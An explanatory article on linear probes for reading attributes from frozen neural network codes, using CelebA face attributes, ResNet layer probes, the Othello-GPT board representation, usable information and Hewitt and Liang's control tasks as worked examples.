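# Linear probes for individual attributes, and average precision as the score for rare ones

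## Latent codes, attributes and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers of a larger, already-trained neural network. Researchers use it to test whether a very simple calculation on those numbers can recover one property of the input, such as whether the person in a photograph wears glasses. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to two 2015 studies of word vectors, and Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

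A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using adjustable multipliers called weights, and the result is the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs fit a set of examples. The output of a chosen layer is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the input at that point. This vector is the latent code, z, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder, f, so z = f(x) for an input x. Codes are often much shorter than inputs. For example, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, turns a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (about 150,000 numbers) into a code of 512 numbers.

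The researcher chooses which layer to take the codes from. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected codes from 1,697 vision models, always using the last layer before the "head", the part that produces the final answer. They reasoned that early layers still follow the geometry of the picture, while the head's output has already been reduced to the categories of the original task. Whichever layer is used, no entry of the vector is labelled "bald" or "smiling". If the property is there, it is usually spread over many entries, and finding it requires a fitted classifier.

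Freezing an encoder means keeping its weights fixed while training something else on its codes. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to predict whether annotators had marked a face as "Attractive". The last layer's input is a code of 512 numbers, computed by layers that were not trained on these labels.

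### Training a probe

To probe for an attribute, the researcher runs every input through the frozen encoder and stores the codes. Each code gets the label y = 1 if its input has the attribute and y = 0 if it does not. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to one part of the labelled codes and scores it on the rest.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It has one weight for each entry of the code, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. The weighted sum w·z + b is the score, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

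p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

A score of zero gives p = 0.5, so calling an input positive when p exceeds 0.5 is the same as calling it positive when its score is above zero. The codes with score zero form a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in the space of codes, and w is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the positive side.

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N training examples:

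L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any example. For the code z = (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. If the input has the attribute, the example adds 0.20 to the sum; if it does not, it adds 1.70, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y)z, so each training step moves w towards the codes of positives the probe has scored too low and away from the codes of negatives it has scored too high. The loss is convex in w and b, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, which Alain and Bengio count among the method's practical advantages. Other linear fits, such as support vector machines and least squares, use the same weighted sum with a different loss.

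The encoder has to stay fixed because the probe is meant to measure what the codes already contain. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. If the training signal reached the encoder, it would change the codes until the attribute became easy to predict, and the score would then describe the changed network. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) also trained linear classifiers on a network's features, but they first tuned the network on the same attributes. That makes sense if the aim is to predict attributes well, but the resulting accuracies cannot show how much the network had learned about those attributes before the tuning.

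Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be linear. A powerful enough classifier could tell from a photograph's pixels alone whether the person wears glasses, so its success on a latent code may reflect the classifier's own power rather than how the code represents the attribute. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so its success is better evidence that the encoder has put the attribute into an accessible form. A network's own last layer also typically performs this kind of operation. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov summarises, hold that anyone who wants to estimate the total information in a code should use the most complex probe available. That is a different quantity from the one a linear probe measures, which is how accessible the information is. Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples when codes are long and examples are few, which is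 why the held-out examples matter.

Each attribute gets its own w and b because a face can have several attributes at once, such as baldness, a smile and glasses. Separate scores also show differences that an average would hide. When Liu and colleagues tested a network trained only to tell people apart, its top layer predicted attributes tied to identity, such as gender, better than earlier layers did, but it did relatively worse on expressions and hats. With a frozen encoder, fitting forty probes one at a time gives the same result as fitting them together, because they share no trainable weights. Attributes can affect one another when a whole network is trained on all forty together. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, found that biases learned on very rare attributes carried over to common ones.

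Probes for different attributes can rely on the same information when those attributes are correlated. In the face data that Park and He examined, the lipstick label has a correlation of 0.80 with heavy makeup and −0.79 with "Male". A lipstick probe could therefore do fairly well even if the code contains no information about lips.

### CelebA

Those face data are CelebA, the running example here, which Liu and colleagues released. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each photograph has forty yes-or-no attributes. The official split assigns 162,770 images to training, 19,867 to validation (for choosing settings) and 19,962 to testing. No person appears in more than one part, so a probe can't score well on "Bald" in testing by recognising particular bald actors from training.

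The attributes vary widely in prevalence, the share of images that have them. According to Zhang and colleagues' training-set figures, "Smiling" applies to 48% of images and "Bald" to 2.3%, or about 3,700 images. Fourteen of the forty attributes fall below 10%. For two others, "Young" and "No Beard", images without the attribute are the rare ones.

The labels vary in quality. Liu and colleagues got them from "a professional labeling company" and did not describe how its staff worked. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the images. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and on high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face their agreement was no better than a coin toss. The team also found 5,068 pairs of images showing the same face in the same shot. Every attribute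 had contradictory labels on some of these pairs, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. They then checked the original labels for the 12 consistent attributes against a consensus of two annotators. The table lists some of their results alongside the prevalences from Zhang and colleagues.

| Attribute | Prevalence | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | Original "yes" labels judged wrong | Original "no" labels judged wrong |
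|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Beard | 83.4% | 34 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 48.2% | 17 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Smiling | 48.0% | 141 | not audited | not audited |
| Pointy Nose | 27.6% | 490 | not audited | not audited |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 3 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Gray Hair | 4.2% | 37 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 2.3% | 18 | 43.4% | 0.4% |

Other checks also found that errors are common, but their estimates of the error rate differ. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports 15 mislabelled images among 100 drawn at random, and mentions missing "No Beard" tags in particular. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, put the accuracy of individual labels at 85%, based on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels for each attribute. This sampling gives the error-prone "yes" labels of rare attributes far more weight than they have in the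 dataset, so an average image probably has fewer than the six wrong labels that 85% would imply. Some labels also depend on judgement. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, compared the original labels with an AI model's answers on 1,000 images. The two matched 79.5% of the time, and where they differed, human reviewers sided more often with the model on 20 attributes and with the original labels on the other 20.

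A probe's held-out score measures agreement with the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Wu and colleagues corrected the "Mouth Slightly Open" labels and trained four networks on various combinations of old and new labels. Networks trained on the old labels reached about 94% accuracy when tested on the old labels, but only 85 to 86% when tested on the corrected ones. Networks that used corrected labels throughout reached just over 95%. So the 94% partly reflects how well the networks reproduced the labelling company's habits.

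### Counting right and wrong answers

Once a classifier has a threshold, every test example falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. True positives have the attribute and are flagged by the classifier. False negatives have the attribute but are not flagged. False positives are flagged but lack the attribute, and true negatives lack it and are not flagged. All the common rates are calculated from these four counts.

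The next table works them out for "Bald" on an imaginary 10,000 faces, 230 of them bald. It uses real error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for two versions of a network trained on all forty attributes. The arithmetic is the same for these whole networks as for probes. The first version had ordinary training. In the second, errors on the rarer answer counted for more, so that one bald face had as much weight as about 42 faces that weren't bald.

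| Quantity | Definition | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | bald, flagged | 186 | 224 |
| False negatives (FN) | bald, not flagged | 44 | 6 |
| False positives (FP) | not bald, flagged | 49 | 313 |
| True negatives (TN) | not bald, not flagged | 9,721 | 9,457 |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 99.1% | 96.8% |
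| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 79% | 42% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 81% | 97% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The second network finds nearly every bald face, and yet most of the faces it flags are not bald. A false positive rate of 3.2% sounds small, but it applies to 9,770 people. Writing π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the relation is

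precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class, so they don't depend on the proportion of bald faces, but precision does. If half the faces were bald, the second network's precision would be 97% with the same R and F.

Label errors also affect accuracy, precision and recall by different amounts. If the audit by Wu and colleagues holds for these 10,000 faces, about 100 of the 230 labelled bald are not bald, and about 40 of the others are. (The second figure is uncertain because it comes from four errors in a sample of 972.) A detector that always agreed with the auditors would then flag about 170 faces, about 130 of them labelled bald. Scored against CelebA's labels, it would have 98.6% accuracy, 76% precision and 57% recall. The ordinary network in the table does better on all three, presumably because it has learned what the labelling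 company tended to call bald.

Every count in the table also depends on the threshold. Two other scores common in work on probes, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and average precision, don't require a threshold because they depend only on how the classifier ranks the examples.

### Separable and recoverable

A set of labelled codes is linearly separable if some hyperplane puts all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. An attribute is linearly recoverable if a linear probe predicts it better than chance on examples it was not trained on. Recoverability, unlike separability, comes in degrees. The literature often blurs the two. Alain and Bengio, for example, speak of the "level of linear separability" when they report how well their probes predict.

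A probe that perfectly separates the training faces may still be useless on new ones. In a space of d dimensions, a hyperplane can split any d + 1 points in general position (no accidental alignments) in every possible way. With codes of 512 numbers, 500 training faces will therefore almost always be separable, even if their labels were assigned at random. When the separation is perfect, multiplying w and b by larger and larger factors keeps lowering the loss, so the fit never converges. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength on the validation set.

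An attribute can be highly recoverable from latent codes even when no hyperplane separates the two classes cleanly, for example when the classes overlap only at their edges. In CelebA, the labels alone make clean separation unlikely, because two copies of the same photograph have almost the same code but sometimes have opposite labels. For real attributes on large datasets, it therefore makes more sense to measure how recoverable an attribute is than to test whether its classes separate cleanly.

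Answering that question raises two more, which the following cases address. First, what can a researcher conclude about a code from a probe's score, when the score also depends on the probe, the labels and the examples? Second, which score should the researcher use, especially when only one face in forty has the attribute?

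## What linear probes read from image classifiers and an Othello model

A linear probe can score low for at least two reasons. The code may lack the information, or it may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Experiments on image classifiers and on a small model of the board game Othello show how much these two situations can differ.

### Probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear probe to the output of each layer in several image classifiers. Each probe predicted the same categories the classifier was trained to predict, rather than an extra attribute such as "Bald". When there are more than two categories, a probe computes one weighted sum per category, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one.

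One of the networks was ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, so a random guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The table gives the share of validation images that the probes got wrong at the input and after each of the network's 16 main blocks.

| Position of the probe | Channels | Error, from first block to last |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
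| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

Every block but one lowered the error, but part of the decline may come from how Alain and Bengio shortened the codes. A layer's output in this network is a stack of grids, called channels, and they pooled each grid into a single number to keep the probes small. If they treated the input the same way, the first probe received only three numbers per photograph, roughly its overall colour, and its error of 0.99 is weak evidence about what a linear probe could do with all the pixels. Later codes are also longer, which gives the probe more numbers to use. But code length can't explain the whole trend. It stays at 1,024 in blocks 8 to 13 while the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51, and the doubling from 512 to 1,024 just before those blocks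 brought no improvement.

Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, showed the same smooth improvement with depth after two weeks of training. Here the probes used 1,000 randomly chosen entries from each layer, although some layers had as many as 426,320.

A smaller network, built to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, produced a stranger result. Before any training, when all its weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes sense. The convolution before it only computes weighted sums of pixels, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of pixels, so that step gives a linear probe nothing it could not have found for itself. The ReLU is the first step that does. (Later work on probes uses untrained networks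 as a baseline for this reason.)

### The data processing inequality

These results seem to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory. The entropy H(Y) of an attribute measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the input. For "Smiling", which applies to 48% of CelebA images, it is almost exactly 1 bit. For "Bald", at 2.3%, it is only 0.16 bits, because a guess of "not bald" is nearly always right. The mutual information between the attribute and a code is the amount by which the code reduces this uncertainty:

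I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The data processing inequality concerns any Z that someone computes from X alone. In that case

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

The probes predicted the category far better from block 16 of ResNet-50 than from block 1, even though block 16 cannot hold more information about the category. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, and no calculation can add information about the category that its input did not contain. For the same reason, block 1 cannot hold more information about the category than the pixels.

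The two facts are compatible because they concern different quantities. Mutual information depends on the best prediction that any calculation could make from the code, while a linear probe's error depends on the best prediction that a weighted sum can make. A layer can therefore throw information away and still make what remains easier to use. For example, if the positives are at −2 and 2 on a line and the negatives are at 0, no single cut-off separates them. If the next layer outputs the absolute value, it loses the sign, but the positives are now all at 2 and the negatives at 0, so a cut-off at 1 separates them.

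Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who needed to run away. They also explain that because a classifier's final step is linear, training pushes the last layer towards representations in which the classes are linearly separable. The training objective doesn't directly require this of earlier layers, and they regard the steady improvement in linear separability there as a by-product that still needs an explanation.

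### The Othello model

The probes on the image classifiers were trained to predict the same target as the networks themselves, but the Othello probes were trained to predict something the network never had to output. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

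Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict a legal next move from the preceding moves alone, with no access to the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

To find out whether the codes contained the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the 512 numbers at a given layer. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer of ReLU units, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer.

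Most of the linear probe's success, at an error of 20.4%, comes from recognising empty tiles. A linear probe can easily detect whether a tile is occupied, because a tile stays occupied once someone has played there. A game starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so on average about 34 of the 64 tiles, or 53%, are occupied. (The paper gives the error of always guessing "empty" as 53% in its text and 47% in a footnote; the disc count supports 53%.) A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of tiles. If all the real probe's mistakes were about colour, it got the colour right for about 62% of discs.

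Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board, if it had one, "does not have a simple linear form". This was a reasonable inference, and it mattered to many researchers because linear codes are much easier to study. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that, before he found the answer, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a calculation on top of an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, a member of the original team, thought the code was truly nonlinear.

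Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that Olah was right. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they used the same trained model but labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was almost perfect. The table shows the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
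|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use what the probe finds, so both teams also edited the codes. Nanda and colleagues added their linear probe's weight vectors to the model's codes, for example to turn one disc from "theirs" into "mine". They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, over 1,000 test positions. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the codes in repeated small steps until the nonlinear probe gives the desired answer, reduced it to 0.12. The simpler edit worked as well, which is good evidence that the model's later layers depend on the direction the linear probe found.

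The Othello model may not depend on its representation of the board for every prediction. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the model has a second, simpler way to find legal moves when few empty tiles remain. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the model probably uses both methods together.

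The finding held up in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of Othello models, which reports that linear probes succeed even on a model with a single layer.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence, from seven families of language model trained on the game, that these models learn the layout of the board. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of whether the latest move had flipped a given tile. Because few tiles flip on any one move, they reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. The F1 score reached 97%.

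### Colour as a product

The linear probes fail on black and white because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then c = mt.

| Disc | Player to move | m | t | c = m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
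| mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| theirs | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| theirs | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a code contains m and t, and a linear probe computes the score am + dt + b. To get all four cases right, the score must be positive in the first and last rows:

a + d + b > 0 and −a − d + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0. The score must also be negative in the two middle rows:

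a − d + b < 0 and −a + d + b < 0

Adding these gives 2b < 0. The two cannot both be true, so no choice of weights works. This function is XOR, or "exclusive or", the standard example of something a linear classifier cannot compute.

A linear classifier can get three of the four cases right. For example, the score m + t − 1 is positive only in the first row and misclassifies only the last. But if the four cases are equally common, logistic regression won't find this solution. Neither m nor t is correlated with colour on its own, so the slope of the loss is zero when all the weights are zero. Because the loss is convex, those weights are the best fit, and the probe gives every disc a probability of 0.5 even though m and t together determine its colour exactly.

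The real linear probe's small advantage probably has several sources. One is likely that the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one more, so "theirs" is somewhat more common than "mine". A disc is therefore a little more likely to be white when Black is about to move, so the turn alone is a weak clue to colour.

A hidden layer solves the problem with two units. For values of ±1, the product equals |m + t| − 1, and the absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs:

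c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes computed the colour themselves from two simpler variables in the code. His other results fit this account well. When he trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move, it predicted black and white almost perfectly, and so did a probe trained only on positions with White to move. With t fixed at +1, colour is m, and with t fixed at −1, it is −m. The two probes should therefore point in opposite directions, and they very nearly did. Training one linear probe on all positions mixes these two directions, which cancel out.

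The proof applies only to weighted sums of m and t. If a network computes their product and stores it along another direction in the code, a linear probe can read it. Contributors to the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that this may happen by accident in language models, for example because a network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. They add that 75% accuracy on a balanced XOR task is weak evidence for such a direction, since a probe can reach it by getting three of the four cases right. In one small model, a contributor found scores above 75% only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000.

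### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that depends on who is trying to use it. They begin with a set V of permitted classifiers, which they call a predictive family. For linear probes, V contains every logistic regression on the code. They then define

H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average of −log f[z](y) over all classifiers f in V

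H_V(Y) = the same quantity when the classifiers do not receive z

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

The average in the first line is the cross-entropy loss that a probe minimises in training. The second line is the loss of the best constant prediction. For "Bald", that prediction is a probability of 2.3% for every face, and its loss is 0.16 bits. Usable information is the difference, which a researcher can estimate by subtracting a probe's held-out loss from the loss of the constant prediction. The true value is never negative, because V must include classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the code, such as a linear probe with all its weights at zero. If V contains every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information.

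In the Othello example with four equally common cases, the pair (m, t) has 1 bit of mutual information with colour but 0 bits of linearly usable information. If a layer adds the product mt to the code, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with a general's plans as the original text, but an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this does not violate the original theorem, since processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

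In ResNet-50, the linearly usable information about the category rose from block to block, even though the total information could not. Usable information can also be easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate when codes are long. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of limited complexity, the error of an estimate of usable information from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

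### The case for the strongest probe

The definition leaves the choice of V open. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive their preference for the most powerful probe from one equation. They take the purpose of probing to be the estimation of I(Y; Z). A probe's expected loss on new examples equals H(Y | Z) plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

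I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected loss)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the code, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. A linear probe for colour on the pair (m, t) gives a bound of 0 bits, which is correct but useless, while a nonlinear probe gives 1 bit. On this view, it makes no sense to worry that a powerful probe has "just learned the task", because the probe could not have succeeded on new examples unless the code contained the information.

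This argument about total information is sound, but Pimentel and colleagues show that total information is nearly the same for every code. For BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context, they assume that no two different contexts produce exactly the same vector. The vectors then identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning would apply to most image encoders, trained or untrained, since two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same 512 numbers. We would therefore learn something about language or photographs from a perfect probe, but very little about the encoder.

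Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that real probes fall short of perfect ones. They compared how much information about parts of speech probes could extract from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much of this information as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Basque it was 0.06 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible lower estimates to probes that had too little data to learn from. So even their strongest probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. They conclude that future work should study ease of extraction directly, but warn that it is hard to define. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can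 represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a rich code and a probe that has learned the task is valid in information theory after all. Two of the original team then revised the framework. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. Processing can increase this information, and a code can even reduce it. With very few examples, the learner overfit to BERT's long vectors, which made its predictions worse. With unlimited examples, the measure converges to the usable information of Xu and colleagues, or to ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of classifiers includes the true relationship.

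Supporters of simple probes want to know how a model stores information as well as what it stores. Their best example is the Othello model. The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the information was there but was misleading about how the model stored it. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" found directions that Nanda and colleagues could add to the model's activations to change its predictions. Linear probes also have the practical advantage that fitting them is a convex problem, which is partly why Alain and Bengio thought multi-layer probes premature. The choice of probe often matters less than the debate suggests, since Belinkov cites several studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but gave much the same ranking of representations.

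Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the code. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so the probe should be linear too. For the attention heads of a transformer, which combine information from different words, they built a probe shaped like an attention head. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT's codes, while a more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23. But none of the attention heads BERT had learned produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure. A matching probe therefore measures how much information a component could extract, which may be much more than the component uses in practice.

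This seems the most useful way to choose a probe family, because it starts from a definite question. Linear probes are appropriate for testing whether a simple classifier or a network's final layer could use an encoder's codes. In the middle of a network they may be too strict, since the next few layers can compute products and other nonlinear functions.

### Interpreting a failed linear probe

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken low probe scores to mean that a property is absent from a representation, or that it is present but unusable. The Othello results show that neither inference always holds. The model did represent colour information, and any later layer that could combine it with whose turn it was could use it.

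When a well-fitted linear probe fails despite plenty of data, it shows only that no weighted sum of the numbers it reads predicts those labels well for that kind of input. A component that only computes weighted sums therefore cannot predict them well either. This can still be useful to know. Alain and Bengio trained a deliberately awkward 128-layer network with a shortcut that bypassed the first half. The network learned to classify digits and its overall performance showed no problem, but the probes revealed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

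A researcher can check several other explanations for a linear probe's failure before drawing a larger conclusion. The probe may have received only part of the code, as with the pooled channels of ResNet-50 and the 1,000 entries from Inception v3, or it may have had too few examples. If a nonlinear probe on the same code succeeds on held-out examples, the information is there. The information could still be there if that probe fails, because every probe gives only a lower bound on what the code contains, and a code could be as hard to read as an encrypted message.

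A linear probe may also fit poorly because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Fitting separate probes to subsets of the data, as Nanda did for the two players' turns, can expose an attribute that is linear within each subset but cancels out in the whole, though someone has to think of the right subsets. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. For example, they describe a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe would fit squared distance exactly but distance only imperfectly. Squared distance may be the more natural label for the network because the formula for gravity uses it, even if most people would have tested distance.

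## Random labels and untrained networks as checks on a probe

A high probe score can mislead as easily as a low one. The probe may have memorised its labels instead of reading the attribute from the code. The attribute may be just as easy to read from an untrained encoder. Even if training did put the attribute into the code, the model may not use it.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

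In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how quickly a hyperplane's ability to fit arbitrary labels runs out as examples accumulate. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that some hyperplane separates without error is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Up to N = d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. For four points in a plane it gives 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the pattern of disc colours from the Othello example and its reverse. At N = 2(d + 1), exactly half of all labellings are separable, and for large d the share falls from nearly all to almost none close to that point.

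For a code of 512 numbers, the halfway point is 1,026 examples. CelebA has 162,770 training images, about 159 times as many. Hyperplanes can produce only about 2^4,989 of the 2^162,770 possible labellings, so a linear probe has no realistic chance of separating random labels on the full training set. The same holds for random labels as rare as "Bald", since there are about 2^25,700 ways to pick 2.3% of the images. A probe that classified every training face correctly would therefore be using real structure in the codes.

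Studies of language models, by contrast, often have fewer labelled examples than there are numbers in each code. Suppose each code has 4,096 numbers and a researcher has labelled 300 statements as true or false. A linear probe can fit all 2^300 possible labellings perfectly, so only accuracy on held-out statements counts as evidence. Even that accuracy can mislead if the researcher tries every layer and reports the best one. With 100 held-out statements and 32 layers, the best layer would typically reach about 60% on coin-flip labels if the layers' errors were independent.

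### Random tags for words

Held-out examples are also a weaker check when the training and test sets share something the probe can memorise, such as the words in text. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognised each word and remembered its usual tag would do well on new sentences, even if the code contained nothing else about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" happened to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as a past-tense verb. The random tags came from the same 45 parts of speech as the real task, with similar frequencies. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, so its accuracy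 on this control task shows how well it can memorise from the code. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They fitted probes to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that compute a vector for each word in its context. For comparison, they used a version with random weights in those two layers but with the trained model's word vectors as input. The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the last four rows, the figure for random tags can be calculated from the other two.

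| Code | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Second layer | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
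| Untrained layers | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, the linear probe and the large nonlinear probe predict real parts of speech almost equally well, but the nonlinear probe is far better at memorising random tags. That ability could easily account for its 0.1-point advantage on the real task. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, which is a lot for such a simple classifier. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not reliably help.

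The two probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name to draw a distinction that the representation itself did not encode.

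Comparing layers is perhaps more useful. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems slightly worse at parts of speech than the first, and barely better than random weights. But a word's identity is also hardest to recover from the second layer, so a probe that reaches 96.6% there probably relies more on grammatical information that ELMo computed from the context. Alain and Bengio likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang liken them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on both its own ability to learn and the representation it is given.

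Low selectivity is only indirect evidence that a probe memorised words, because a probe that could memorise every word may still use grammatical information when it is available. By Pimentel and colleagues' standard, relying on a word's identity is not a fault anyway. Selectivity is also hard to compare across tasks. For predicting which word another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang used a control with only three random rules, such as "always attach to the first word". A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. That result may be due as much to the three rules being easy to learn as to the probe.

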